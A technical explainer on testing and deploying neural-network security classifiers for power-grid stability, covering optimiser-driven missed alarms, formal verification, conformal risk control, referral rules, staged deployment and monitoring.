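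The 99 survived faults are still useful because each provides a set of curves to compare with the simulation. If the simulator consistently makes oscillations die away too quickly, engineers can see this in a mild disturbance and correct it before a severe one. Comparing the curves therefore gives much stronger evidence than 99 matching labels. But it requires extrapolating from small disturbances to large ones, and some equipment behaves differently only in large ones. For example, a simulator that omits an inverter's disconnection below a certain voltage can still match the recordings of every fault in which the voltage stays above that level.

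Once the engineers had adjusted their models to reproduce the 1996 outage, they could no longer use it as an independent test of those models, just as a developer can't independently test a classifier on cases used to train it. They needed other disturbances to check whether the corrections held more generally.

Records also go out of date as the equipment changes. NERC warns in its board paper that computing load could grow exponentially over the next four years. A ten-year archive of disturbances comes mostly from a grid with far fewer data centres, so a simulator that reproduces every disturbance in the archive may still mispredict the next one.

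## When control decisions act on the classifier's output

A held-out test measures β on insecure cases that testers drew without regard to the classifier's output. This is appropriate for a classifier that only labels the states that demand and weather produce, but not for one whose labels help decide the next operating state, because its mistakes affect which cases it receives.

### How an optimiser finds missed alarms

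Operators choose generator outputs by solving the optimal power flow problem, which is to find the cheapest operating point that meets demand within the grid's limits. An optimiser may try thousands of points, too many to simulate, so researchers have replaced the simulator with neural networks. *Neural Networks for Encoding Dynamic Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2020) uses a security classifier as a constraint in an optimiser for a 14-bus grid. In *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, Su and Zhao (2024) trained a network to estimate an index of synchronism like the one Shen and colleagues use. Their optimiser must keep the estimate above a safety margin, and they tried it on a 500-bus model of western South Carolina.

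Suppose the example operator builds such an optimiser around a classifier with a β of 0.001. In a given quarter-hour, 1,000 candidate points are cheaper than the cheapest secure one, and each is insecure against one contingency. The optimiser takes the cheapest point that the classifier passes, so a single miss among the 1,000 is enough to make it choose an insecure one. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is

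1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

With 100 such candidates it would be 10%, and with 3,000 it would be 95%.

If every quarter-hour were like this, the grid would spend 63% of its time in a state that one of the contingencies would destabilise. Each contingency occurs 0.1 times a year, so the operator should expect an unforeseen instability about every 16 years, compared with every ten years without a dynamic check. The classifier meets the limit that was supposed to extend this interval to 10,000 years, but the optimiser has undone nearly all of the benefit. Restoring the 10,000-year interval would require a β of about one in a million. Showing that the classifier achieves this would take three million insecure cases without a miss, which would need five years of simulation with a hundred runs in parallel.

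Reweighting the test can't correct for this. The optimiser selects only points that the classifier labelled secure, so every insecure point it selects has been misclassified, and β among the selected points is 100% regardless of the test result.

Real errors tend to cluster, though, which made the held-out test less informative but reduces the operator's risk here. If the 1,000 candidates formed ten groups of 100, and the classifier missed either all or none of each group, the chance of an insecure choice would fall to 1%.

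That 1% assumes that cheap candidates are no more error-prone than other insecure cases, which is unlikely. An optimiser will move closer to the security boundary if doing so saves money, so the cheapest secure point usually lies on the boundary, where classifiers make most of their mistakes. Suppose that 1% of insecure cases are both cheap and close to the boundary, and that all the misses are among them. β is still 0.1% overall, but it is 10% for these cases, and the chance that at least one of ten groups passes is 65%.

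Clustered errors also recur, because the optimiser will return to the same mislabelled pocket whenever conditions are similar, perhaps on every windy winter evening. Many optimisers move continuously towards lower cost instead of choosing from a list, so there is no fixed number of candidates to put into the formula. If a low-cost mislabelled pocket is within reach, such an optimiser may well end up in it.

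The operator can require a higher score before the optimiser accepts a point, and the 2020 paper on the 14-bus grid includes a method for balancing this caution against cost. A stricter threshold removes misses that scored just above the old threshold, but it does little about a small region where the classifier gives unsafe points high scores.

A better test would use the points that the optimiser selects. The operator could run the optimiser and classifier together on forecasts from many different days, then simulate all 100 contingencies at each selected point. If each insecure point is insecure against one contingency, at most 0.1% of selected points may be insecure. To show this, the operator would have to test 2,995 selected points and find none insecure. That takes 299,500 simulations, about as many as the original test. But the result applies only to this classifier with this optimiser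 and these costs. A jump in gas prices would make the optimiser select points on a different part of the boundary, where the classifier may be less accurate.

### Errors that build up over time

So far each quarter-hour has been a separate decision. If a decision also affects later states, one error can lead to others.

The standard result comes from imitation learning, in which developers train a controller to copy an expert's decisions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell considered a controller that makes T decisions in a row, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let e be the average rate at which the controller departs from the expert's decision, measured in states that the expert visits. This is the error rate that a held-out test on the expert's records would estimate. Ross and Bagnell proved that the controller's expected total cost exceeds the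 expert's by at most

eT²

The T² factor appears because a mistake can take the controller into states that the expert never visited. The controller has no training examples for those states, so in the worst case it keeps making mistakes until the end. If the chance of a first mistake is the same at each step, the probability of having made a mistake by step t is at most te, and summing over all T steps gives about eT²/2. The full eT² arises when all the errors occur at the first step and affect every step after it.

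A controller that decides every quarter-hour makes 96 decisions a day. If e were 0.001 and each mistake affected only its own step, the controller would cause about 0.1 bad quarter-hours a day. The bound allows up to 9.2, which is 96 times as many.

This worst case assumes that the controller never recovers. If it returns to familiar states within a few steps, the extra cost grows roughly in proportion to T. A power grid probably lies between the two. Demand and weather largely determine the next state, so a poor choice of generator outputs at 2:00 may not matter at 3:00. But if the controller empties a battery too early in the evening, or wrongly switches a line out of service, the mistake affects the following hours too. A blackout is close to the worst case, because restoring supply can take the rest of the day.

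Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). It starts with a controller trained on the expert's records. Developers run the controller, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert what it should have done in each. They add these answers to the training data, train again, and repeat several times. The controller therefore learns to recover from its own mistakes. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with a limited loss of performance, the controller's total shortfall relative to the expert grows in proportion to T instead of T². This guarantee depends on the error rate in states the controllers visit, which a test on the expert's records can't measure.

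DAgger needs an expert that can label any state, however unusual. Having a person label thousands of states is expensive, but a grid simulator can do it. The developers should also run early versions of the controller only in simulation, because they will make the most mistakes. DAgger's guarantee is still about average error, so the final controller could make very few errors in the states it visits and still fail badly in one of them.

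### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification addresses the worst case by proving that a network's output has a given property for every input in a stated region. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) were, to their knowledge, the first to apply it to power systems, in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. For their classifiers, an operating point counts as secure only if the grid would stay within its limits after each outage on a list, and most of the security criteria are static.

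Each neuron in their networks computes a weighted sum v of its inputs and outputs y = max(v, 0). Everything except the maximum is linear. If v can range from a negative v_min to a positive v_max, an extra variable u that has to be 0 or 1 can replace the maximum:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ v_max × u, y ≤ v − v_min × (1 − u)

These conditions force y to equal v when u is 1 and 0 when u is 0. Writing them out for every neuron turns the trained network into a mixed-integer linear program. Solvers for such programs can find a minimum and prove that no lower value exists.

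The network outputs one score for "secure" and one for "insecure", and the higher score determines the label. To check an operating point that the network labels insecure, an engineer defines a box around it in which each input can change by up to h. A solver then finds the smallest value of the insecure score minus the secure score in the box. If that minimum is positive, every point in the box gets the label "insecure", including untested points. If not, the solver returns a point at which the label changes. The engineer can also use the solver to find the largest h for which the whole box has a single label.

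For a 9-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis trained a network with four inputs and 150 neurons. They also made a sparse version by setting 80% of the weights to zero and retraining the rest. On 1,500 test cases, the sparse version was 97.8% accurate and missed 15 of 1,174 insecure cases, a β of 1.3%.

One of their questions was how much wind power the neural network would accept. The grid can actually take up to 92.5% of the wind farm's capacity. The solver's first answers were 97.4% for the original network and 99.1% for the sparse one, but these came from impossible operating points, where one generator would have had to absorb all the wind power. When the researchers required generation and demand to balance within that generator's limits, the answers fell to 90.3% and 89.0%. An engineer who defines the region carelessly can therefore get a valid proof about states that never occur.

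They also asked how far generation and load could rise from their minimum before the network labelled a point insecure. The true limit was about 31.7% of each input's range, and the sparse network's limit was slightly higher. The solver had proved that the network labels every point within its own limit secure, but some of those points are insecure, so in effect it had proved that the network misses alarms there.

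The 162-bus classifier had 17 inputs, 400 neurons and a test accuracy of 99.4%. Starting from zero generation, every point is insecure until at least one input reaches 66.2% of its range. In 22 seconds, the solver proved that the sparse network labels every point up to 65.2% insecure, which the researchers considered reasonably close. But between 65.2% and 66.2%, the network labels some insecure points secure, so it misses some alarms.

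### Adversarial accuracy

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test points that the network labels correctly and for which no change of up to h in each input would alter the label. When h is zero, it equals ordinary test accuracy.

A low adversarial accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the network is bad, because a small change can move a point across the real security boundary, in which case the label should change. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore worked out the correct label for each altered point the solver found, and called the point an adversarial example only if the network's new label was wrong.

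The hardest case was a second classifier for a 162-bus grid, with 29 inputs and the full alternating-current equations. Its test accuracy was 90.5%. When each input could change by 0.1% of its range, the solver found adversarial examples for another 4.2% of the test cases. At 1%, which is smaller than many forecast errors, it found them for another 31.6%, so the classifier was either wrong or a small change away from being wrong in 41% of cases.

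Most of that test set came from close to the security boundary, so the share would be lower in ordinary operation. But an optimiser that minimises cost also works close to the boundary, so for a classifier inside one, the 41% may be more informative than a figure from typical days.

Adversarial accuracy, like ordinary accuracy, counts false alarms and missed alarms together. In a 14-bus study, it stayed above 99% for input changes of up to 1%. But only 15 of the 1,500 test cases were secure. The network mislabelled three of these as insecure even with unchanged inputs, and changes of 1% or less caused three more false alarms. An operator would want to know separately how many insecure cases a small change can turn into missed alarms.

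Adversarial examples can also improve a network. For the 9-bus grid, the researchers searched around the training cases, but not the test cases, and found 1,152 adversarial examples. They added these to the training data and retrained the sparse network. Its test accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, and the share of test cases with an adversarial example at 1% fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. As in DAgger, the new training data came from inputs on which the network had failed.

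### The sizes that verification has reached

Every neuron that can be on or off doubles the number of combinations the solver may have to consider. 150 such neurons give about 10⁴⁵ combinations, and 400 give about 10¹²⁰. Solvers can rule out most combinations in large blocks, but the time they need is hard to predict. Sparse weights made the solver much faster. One proof for the 9-bus grid took 473 seconds with the original network and 2.1 seconds with the sparse one. With the original network for the 162-bus grid, the solver had no answer after 50 minutes.

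Newer verifiers avoid much of this work by replacing each neuron's maximum with straight lines above and below it. They carry these bounds through the network, which is fast but can be inconclusive if the bounds are too loose. A verifier can then split the problem into smaller parts and try again. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) reformulates several grid problems so that such verifiers can handle them. Su and Zhao used one on their 500-bus grid to check whether the estimated stability index would stay positive if renewable output and demand differed from the forecast. They used the result to adjust the optimiser's safety margin and report only a slight increase in cost.

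The largest grid so far, with 793 buses, appears in Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. The paper's networks predict the solution of the optimal power flow problem directly and are not classifiers. The verifier bounds how far any prediction could exceed the grid's limits for loads between 60% and 100% of normal. Giraud and colleagues trained two versions of each network, one in the ordinary way and one with an added penalty based on a quickly computed bound on the worst violation.

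The table gives results for the networks that predict the voltage at every bus. Each number is how far a predicted voltage exceeds its permitted range, as a multiple of a reference voltage close to normal.

| Grid | Ordinary training: worst of 5,000 test cases | Ordinary training: proven upper limit | With penalty: worst of 5,000 test cases | With penalty: proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
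| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

On the 793-bus grid, the ordinary network's worst violation in the test cases was 0.01 times the reference voltage, compared with 0.05 for the other network, so a developer who looked only at those cases would choose the ordinary one. But the verifier's proven limit on violations was 53 times the reference voltage for the ordinary network and 0.35 for the other. Each network's real worst case lies between its test result and its proven limit. The limits may be too high, because the researchers stopped each search after a few minutes. Even so, a violation of 0.35 would be large on a grid that normally keeps voltages within about 6% of nominal, and Giraud and colleagues accept that this figure might have to come down before widespread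 use.

Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, verified networks that pass information along the lines of the grid, one step per layer. In a three-layer network, the predicted voltage at a bus depends only on buses up to three steps away, typically 15 to 35 buses on a 118-bus grid, and the verifier can ignore the rest. When power injections could vary by 1%, they proved that 77% of the predicted voltages would stay within the permitted range, in about 17 seconds per case. A security classifier that gives the whole grid a single label depends on every bus, so the verifier can't ignore any of them. The study's only grid classifier, which predicts whether an outage will set off a cascade of failures, covered 24 buses.

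These studies have verified networks that predict operating points on systems of up to 793 buses, and a stability estimate around a single forecast on a system of 500. The largest of them to cover classifiers like the example operator's is still the 2019 study, which used 162 buses and mostly static criteria.

### What the proofs leave open

The cascade classifier shows that a proof of robustness is little evidence that the labels are right. Its best version had a test accuracy of 81.4%. Tumlin and colleagues proved that small input changes could not alter the label for 99 out of 100 randomly chosen test cases. If those 100 cases were typical, about 19 of the labels were wrong, and the proof guarantees that nearly all of those would stay wrong under small changes.

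A proof covers the network's behaviour over a stated region of inputs. It doesn't show that the simulator's labels are right.

To prove that labels are correct, the verifier needs the physics of the grid as well as the neural network. This is possible when the physics can be written as ordinary equations that don't involve time. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) includes the steady-state equations in the verification problem and bounds the neural network's worst prediction error on grids of 14 to 200 buses. Dynamic stability is much harder because the correct label depends on how the grid behaves over several seconds. *Closing the Loop* (2022) describes an attempt to predict how well oscillations die away around a planned North Sea wind power hub. The researchers had the full physical model but found the relationship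 too complex for a guarantee over all inputs.

Without such a guarantee, an engineer could simulate one case and prove that the network gives the same label throughout a small box around it. Covering every possible state this way is infeasible because, with 29 inputs and boxes that span 2% of each input's range, it would take about 2 × 10⁴⁹ boxes. The correct label could also change inside a box, and the proof would not show this.

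Another approach is to train a network to produce an energy function, which engineers can use to show that a disturbed grid will settle. A valid function supports a conclusion about the grid model itself, not just about a network's labels. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) and *Neural-Analytica Energy Functions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) both use formal verification for small systems and sampled checks for larger ones, because the computation needed for a proof rises steeply with system size. The 2025 paper argues that enough successes on small and medium systems make validity on the medium ones "almost assured". This may well be true, but it is an extrapolation from the systems checked, and conclusions about a large grid would still depend on sampled cases.

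## Fallbacks, staged deployment and monitoring

Most of the published classifiers described so far miss between 1% and 10% of insecure cases, while the example operator can tolerate 0.1%. The operator could still use one of them if the classifier referred doubtful cases to a slower method or a person. β would then count only the insecure cases that the classifier clears without referral.

### How referral lowers the missed-alarm rate

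If a classifier misses 1% of insecure cases and a referral rule sends 95% of those misses to the simulator, the remaining β is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%, which is half the operator's limit. The expected time between unforeseen instabilities rises from 1,000 years to 20,000. For the two error rates Huang and colleagues reported, 2.5% and 10.5%, the rule would have to refer 96% and 99% of the misses, respectively, to bring β down to 0.1%.

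The simplest rule uses the classifier's own score to clear high-scoring cases, raise an alarm for low-scoring ones, and refer the rest to simulation. This works to the extent that the classifier's misses lie near the security boundary and get intermediate scores. If the rule refers 10% of pairs, the operator must run ten extra simulations for each state, which takes nine and a half minutes on one machine.

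If the operator simulates every alarm as well as every referral, both lead to the same action, so a referral rule based on the score only makes the threshold for "secure" stricter. A separate referral rule helps only if it uses information the score lacks, such as whether the current network configuration appeared in the training data.

The figure of 95% needs evidence too. To show it with the usual confidence, the operator would have to collect 59 misses and find that the rule referred all of them. At a β of 1%, collecting that many takes about 5,900 insecure cases. But 5,900 insecure cases without an unreferred miss are already enough to bound the combined β at 0.05%. Measuring the two stages separately therefore doesn't reduce the number of cases needed, and the operator may as well test the classifier and its referral rule as one system.

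### When barriers multiply

As with two classifiers, the operator can't simply multiply the failure rates of its barriers. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of insecure cases and an independent-looking detector fails to refer 5% of insecure cases. The product is again 0.05%, but the true combined rate is

P(classifier misses) × P(detector fails, given that the classifier missed)

and the second factor equals 5% only if the errors are independent. If every case that the classifier misses is also among the detector's 5%, the combined rate is 1%, and the detector has achieved nothing. A correlation of only 0.1 between the two kinds of error gives 0.27%, more than five times the product.

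Some correlation between the two barriers' failures is likely. Developers often train both barriers on the same simulated cases, so both are weak where those cases are sparse. Both may also read the same instruments, so a wrong voltage measurement can make an unusual state look ordinary to both.

The simulator shares errors with the classifier more directly, because the classifier learned from the simulator's labels. If the simulator gets a case wrong, referring the case to it usually produces the same wrong answer a minute later. If the simulator misses 2% of real instabilities, an operator that referred every case to it would still miss that 2%. Relays that disconnect load when the measured frequency drops too far are a more independent barrier because they respond to the real grid, although engineers may have used a simulator to choose the relays' settings.

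### Simulating the riskiest cases first

Cremer and Strbac use conventional assessments to check the cases where relying on the classifier is riskiest. A cost-based threshold first gives each case the label with the lower expected cost. The risk is that cost multiplied by the probability that the state occurs. They assess cases in descending order of risk until the computing budget runs out, replacing the classifier's label with each result.

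On the six-bus grid, the classifier mislabelled 20 of 1,500 cases for one contingency, and all 20 were among the first 59 on the ranked list. On the harder French data, the classifiers mislabelled 1,093 of 16,500 test cases (1,500 states under each of 11 contingencies). The first 2,215 assessments corrected 547 of these errors, about half. The estimated risk halved sooner, after 1,167 assessments, because the ranking puts the errors with the most serious consequences first.

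About one assessment in four found an error, compared with one in fifteen if the cases had been chosen at random. That is a large gain, but 546 errors remained among the 14,285 unassessed cases, a rate of 3.8%. The rule in the example performs much better, catching 95% of misses. These totals also combine missed alarms with false alarms, so they don't give β.

Cremer and Strbac compared their ranking with a scheme that first assessed the cases a standard classifier had labelled secure. Under that scheme, the estimated risk fell slowly until about 15,000 assessments. They took this to mean that false alarms contributed more to the risk than missed insecure cases did. When faults are rare, the cost-based ranking can therefore use many simulations to confirm that alarms were false. An operator with a cap on β would do better to rank only the cases labelled secure, using the probability that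 each is insecure and how often its contingency occurs.

With a fixed computing budget, the operator also has to accept the classifier's label without simulation for more cases in bad weather, when more of them are doubtful. An operator could instead simulate every case above a fixed level of doubt and apply its strict static limits whenever the simulations don't finish in time. The workload would then vary, but no case above that level would rely on the classifier's label alone.

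### Referral on a real operator's archive

Cerar, Sodin and colleagues (2026), in *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening*, tested a method that refers cases when it has no comparable past simulations. The method estimates the critical clearing time, the longest a fault can last before the generators fall out of step. For a new state, it looks up earlier simulated states with exactly the same lines in service and averages their clearing times for the same fault location, giving more weight to the most similar states. If it finds none, it gives no estimate.

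The tests of the method used two archives. One contained 21,783 synthetic states of a 39-bus test grid, with 1,044,797 simulated faults. The other contained 4,393 states that ELES, the Slovenian transmission operator, recorded over seven months, with 322,823 simulated faults. The method produced an estimate for 99.9996% of faults in the synthetic archive and 73.47% in the Slovenian one. When it could use only states recorded before the one in question, as in a control room, the Slovenian figure dropped to 56.34%. Among the faults that had an estimate both with and without this restriction, the average error rose by only 10%, so the shortage of comparable states was a bigger problem than the accuracy of the estimates.

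In the synthetic archive no line was ever out of service, so every state had the same line configuration. The Slovenian archive contained 1,785 different line configurations, of which 1,049 each occurred in only one state. Those that recurred usually did so within a few hours and then disappeared. When the archive was frozen at each of nine dates, between 0% and 2.84% of later states had a match in it, so a frozen archive was almost useless for later states.

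Much of the low coverage comes from the strict definition of a match. The model includes neighbouring countries, and all the lines whose status changed were outside Slovenia. Matching on Slovenian lines and loads alone would put every state in one group. When the researchers dropped the matching requirement in samples of 300 states, the average error on comparable cases fell, but the largest error rose by 4.5% to 22%. The strict definition may be too cautious, but it is hard to know in advance which foreign outages matter.

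For screening, the researchers called a state unsafe if at least one of its simulated faults had a critical clearing time below a threshold. Their rule referred a state if any estimated clearing time was below the threshold or any fault had no estimate. Recall is the share of unsafe states that the rule referred.

| Archive | Threshold | Unsafe states | Recall | States referred | Recall gained over random referral |
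|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100 ms | 514 | 70.23% | 1.79% | 68.4 points |
| Synthetic | 150 ms | 2,207 | 90.85% | 10.49% | 80.4 points |
| Synthetic | 200 ms | 5,908 | 94.47% | 27.49% | 67.0 points |
| Slovenian | 100 ms | 0 | undefined | 40.31% | undefined |
| Slovenian | 150 ms | 666 | 92.49% | 51.10% | 41.4 points |
| Slovenian | 200 ms | 2,740 | 97.52% | 81.27% | 16.3 points |

The top row is a real example of the problem with accuracy. The rule missed about 153 of the 514 unsafe states (30%) and wrongly referred about 30 safe ones. Its accuracy was still 99.2%, because it made only about 183 errors in 21,783 states. Calling every state safe would have been 97.6% accurate.

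The highest recall in the table, 97.52%, came from referring 81% of the states. Referring 81% at random would have caught 81% of the unsafe ones. A perfect rule would have had to refer 62%, the share of states that were unsafe by this definition. The researchers stress that this share depends on the chosen threshold and faults, and isn't an assessment of the Slovenian grid. A standard machine-learning model that also referred 81% of the states had almost the same recall. All the recall figures come from tests in which the method could also use later states, so it would have had to refer more in live use.

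For the example operator, 56% coverage would leave 44 of every hundred pairs to the simulator. Running three simulations in parallel could handle these within 15 minutes, so the workload would be manageable for the present state but prohibitive for a thousand forecasts.

Cerar and colleagues also point out that each simulation stopped four seconds after the fault began, so an instability that developed later would have counted as stable. Because the estimates are averages of these results, they would then be too optimistic, and the method could clear a state that it should have referred. The researchers didn't rerun any cases with a longer window, so the size of the effect is unknown.

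### Setting the referral threshold by conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing how cautious a rule must be to keep its average error below a target. Suppose the example operator sets aside 999 insecure cases that were not used in training and records the highest "secure" score the classifier gives any of them. The classifier then clears a new case only if its score is higher than that, and refers all others.

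If a new insecure case comes from the same mix as the 999, all 1,000 cases are equally likely to have the highest score. The classifier clears the new case only if it scores higher than all 999, and the chance of that is at most one in a thousand. This bound holds regardless of how the classifier works or how good it is.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved the general version. Let λ measure the caution of the rule, R(λ) its average loss on n calibration cases, B the largest possible loss and r the target. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

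n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ r

and the expected loss on the next case is then at most r. On the grid, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so the condition becomes (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ r. With fewer than 999 calibration cases, no threshold can satisfy it for an r of 0.001, and the operator has to refer everything.

The loss must never increase as the rule becomes more cautious. Misses meet this condition because a stricter threshold can never clear more cases. A loss that counts both misses and false alarms does not, because false alarms increase as misses decrease. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on a form of stability in how the method picks λ. A loss that never increases guarantees this stability, but other losses may also provide it.

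The method uses 999 cases, a third of the 2,995 in the held-out test, but its guarantee is weaker because the target holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 999 cases, there is a 37% chance that the operator's threshold has a true β above 0.1%. If the operator instead sets the threshold at the highest score among 2,995 cases, that chance falls to 5%, the same as in the held-out test. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments, on images of gut polyps, the target was a 10% miss rate. The average over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, but the standard deviation across splits was 1.1 percentage points, so many splits were above 10%.

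The guarantee also doesn't limit the workload. A single insecure case with a score of 0.9999 among the 999 would force the operator to refer nearly every case. A bad classifier with a conformal threshold therefore still meets the guarantee, but it may save no simulations.

### What happens to the guarantee under shift

The proof assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution would be the same in any order. This assumption fails if the next case comes from a grid that has changed since calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound that still applies, but it adds up the differences between the new case's distribution and that of each calibration case, so it quickly becomes uninformative. If the calibration cases are independent draws from one mix, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Let d be the largest difference between any event's probability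 under the old mix and its probability under the new one. The expected miss rate is then at most r + d. If d is 1%, the operator's guarantee weakens from 0.1% to 1.1%, and more calibration data from the old mix cannot improve it.

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) measured such a decline in simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. The researchers used conformal risk control to decide whether a newly trained controller was fit for use. A controller counted as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of a specified mix of conditions. A separate model predicted each controller's risk, and the researchers used about 500 other controllers to calculate a safety margin to add to the prediction. They approved a controller if its predicted risk plus the margin was at most 5%, and rejected it if the prediction alone exceeded 5%. Otherwise, the system abstained and a conventional controller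 took over.

The guarantee was that at most 10% of controllers would be both approved and unsafe. In the simulations, 4.4% of approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative method. This share rose to 7.2% when the actual conditions differed from the specified mix by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Recalibrating on recent data reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. These figures are shares of approved controllers, while the guarantee is a share of all controllers, so the 19.4% is not strictly comparable with the 10%, but the share of unsafe controllers clearly rose as the mismatch grew. Jang and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only relative to the simulator and the specified conditions.

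A limit on the share of bad controllers is useful to a company that approves hundreds of them. A grid operator installs one classifier and needs to know how many insecure cases that classifier will miss, so the operator should calibrate on cases.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports a similar result on simulated power grids. A fast linear approximation scored each line outage by how badly it would overload other lines, and outages with low scores skipped the full calculation. Manoharan set the threshold on past data so that at most 15% of the skipped outages would cause an overload. When the grid became more stressed, that share reached between 50% and 86% on two of the three test grids. On the largest grid, with 1,354 buses, 97% of one group of outages had scores that indicated no overload,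 although every outage in the group caused one. Adjusting the threshold would not fix this, because no threshold on such a score can separate the dangerous outages from the rest.

Manoharan addresses this by calibrating on the current state. For each new operating point, the method picks a small random sample of outages, regardless of their scores, and runs the full calculation on them. It then uses the results to set the score below which outages can be skipped, with the same kind of upper confidence bound as in a held-out test. If the scores are poor predictors, the method skips fewer outages, but the bound remains valid. The overload rate stayed within the 15% budget on all three grids, and the method avoided 29% to 75% of the full calculations. The method covers only line overloads and assumes that the full power-flow calculation is correct.

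A 15% budget would be meaningless for the example operator, because only 1% of its pairs are insecure and it could skip every pair without exceeding the budget. It can tolerate 35 missed pairs among about 3.5 million a year, or 0.001%. To prove that it meets this limit, it would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen cleared pairs and find none insecure. Each quarter-hour has only 100 pairs, so the operator can't recertify its classifier every quarter-hour, but it can accumulate random checks over months.

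### Detecting unfamiliar cases

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag inputs that differ from the training data, so that the operator can refer them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes detectors built into the classifier from those that run alongside it. A built-in detector needs less computation, but its performance depends on the classifier's. A separate detector can make its own predictions, so it is more likely to fail on different inputs from the classifier.

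The detector also makes errors. Suppose, as before, that the classifier misses 0.1% of familiar insecure cases and every unfamiliar one, and that 1% of insecure cases are unfamiliar. A detector that catches 90% of the unfamiliar cases reduces β to 0.2%, which is still twice the 0.1% limit. Even with a detector that catches 95%, the classifier could miss no more than 0.05% of the familiar cases if β is to stay within the limit.

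False detections are less serious than missed ones because they only add simulations. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar pairs, the operator has to run about five more simulations for each state. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying both rates together, as a maximum false-positive rate at a stated detection rate, because a detector could catch every unfamiliar case by flagging everything.

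The detection rate is hard to measure because nobody has a random sample of the unfamiliar conditions the grid will meet. Developers can withhold some network configurations from training and check whether the detector flags them. If it flags all of 59 withheld configurations, the upper bound on the share it misses is 5%. But the developers chose those configurations, and the grid may next meet a condition they didn't think of, such as a new type of inverter.

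Poor labels can also weaken detectors. Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 detection methods on image data with unreliable labels. Performance fell overall, in ways that were hard to predict, and many methods could not distinguish misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar images.

In the Slovenian study, Cerar and colleagues tested whether seven measures of support, including the distance to the most similar past state, could identify the least reliable estimates. Distance was the best of the seven on the Slovenian data, but on the synthetic grid, withholding the estimates with the greatest distances was slightly worse than withholding estimates at random. An operator that chose a detector because it worked on another grid could therefore make its screening worse.

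A detector that monitors only inputs also can't detect a change in the correct label, as can happen when solar panels replace a conventional generator. The operator knows when equipment changes, so it should base the referral rule for these cases on its own records.

### From silent running to limited authority

An operator can introduce the classifier in stages, with more at stake in each. In silent running (also called shadow mode), the classifier processes live data alongside the existing method, but nobody acts on the classifier's output. Jang and colleagues recommend silent running, simulator checks and regular recalibration for controllers approved using their method.

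With seven simulations in parallel, the example operator can simulate all 100 contingencies for every live state. This gives it 96 insecure pairs a day, or 2,995 in about a month. The cases come from the real mix of states and include real instrument errors and dropped signals, which a test on exact simulated values leaves out. But they come in clusters, and a month of mild weather is a poor guide to winter, so a full year of testing is more sensible. The operator should also simulate a random sample of its forecast states, since looking ahead is the main reason to have a fast classifier.

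During silent running, no person or optimiser acts on the classifier's outputs, so the trial can't show how the grid will change once they do. It also doesn't test the simulator, which still supplies the labels.

In advisory use, control room staff see the alarms, but every existing check and static limit stays in force. A missed alarm then leaves the grid no less safe than before, provided that staff don't become less careful because they see no alarm. This stage lets the operator measure how often staff dismiss true alarms and check whether acting on alarms moves the grid into states that are rare in the test data.

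With limited authority, the classifier may clear some cases without a simulation. The operator could start with network configurations and contingencies well represented in the tests, and keep simulating the rest. It should relax the static limits last, because doing so raises prevalence and so lowers the tolerable β. If an optimiser uses the classifier as a constraint, the classifier needs a separate test on the points the optimiser selects. Where feasible, formal verification can check the regions those points come from.

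A good safety record in the field is almost no evidence about β, so it does not justify promoting the classifier from one stage to the next. A fault strikes an insecure case only once in ten years on average. A classifier that misses 10% of insecure cases, a hundred times the limit, therefore has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without an unforeseen instability, and one that misses every insecure case has a 37% chance.

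### Monitoring and when to test again

Comparing the classifier with the simulator provides evidence much faster. If the operator simulates ten randomly chosen pairs for each state, regardless of the classifier's label, the simulations keep one machine busy for nine and a half minutes in every 15 and produce about 292 insecure cases a month.

The operator could suspend the classifier's authority whenever these checks reveal two missed alarms in the same month.

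| True β | Chance of two or more misses in a month |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% |
| 0.2% | 12% |
| 1% | 79% |

A classifier with an error rate at half the limit would trigger a needless suspension about once in nine years. The rule would usually detect a rate ten times the limit within a month or two, but would take eight or nine months on average to detect a rate twice the limit. Misses that occur together are easier to spot. If an unplanned outage leads to 35 missed pairs in one afternoon, random checks of a tenth of all pairs have an 88% chance of finding at least two. By then the misses have used up the year's allowance, so monitoring can only limit the damage.

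Some changes call for a new test before any misses appear:

| Trigger | Why the old test may no longer apply | Response |
|---|---|---|
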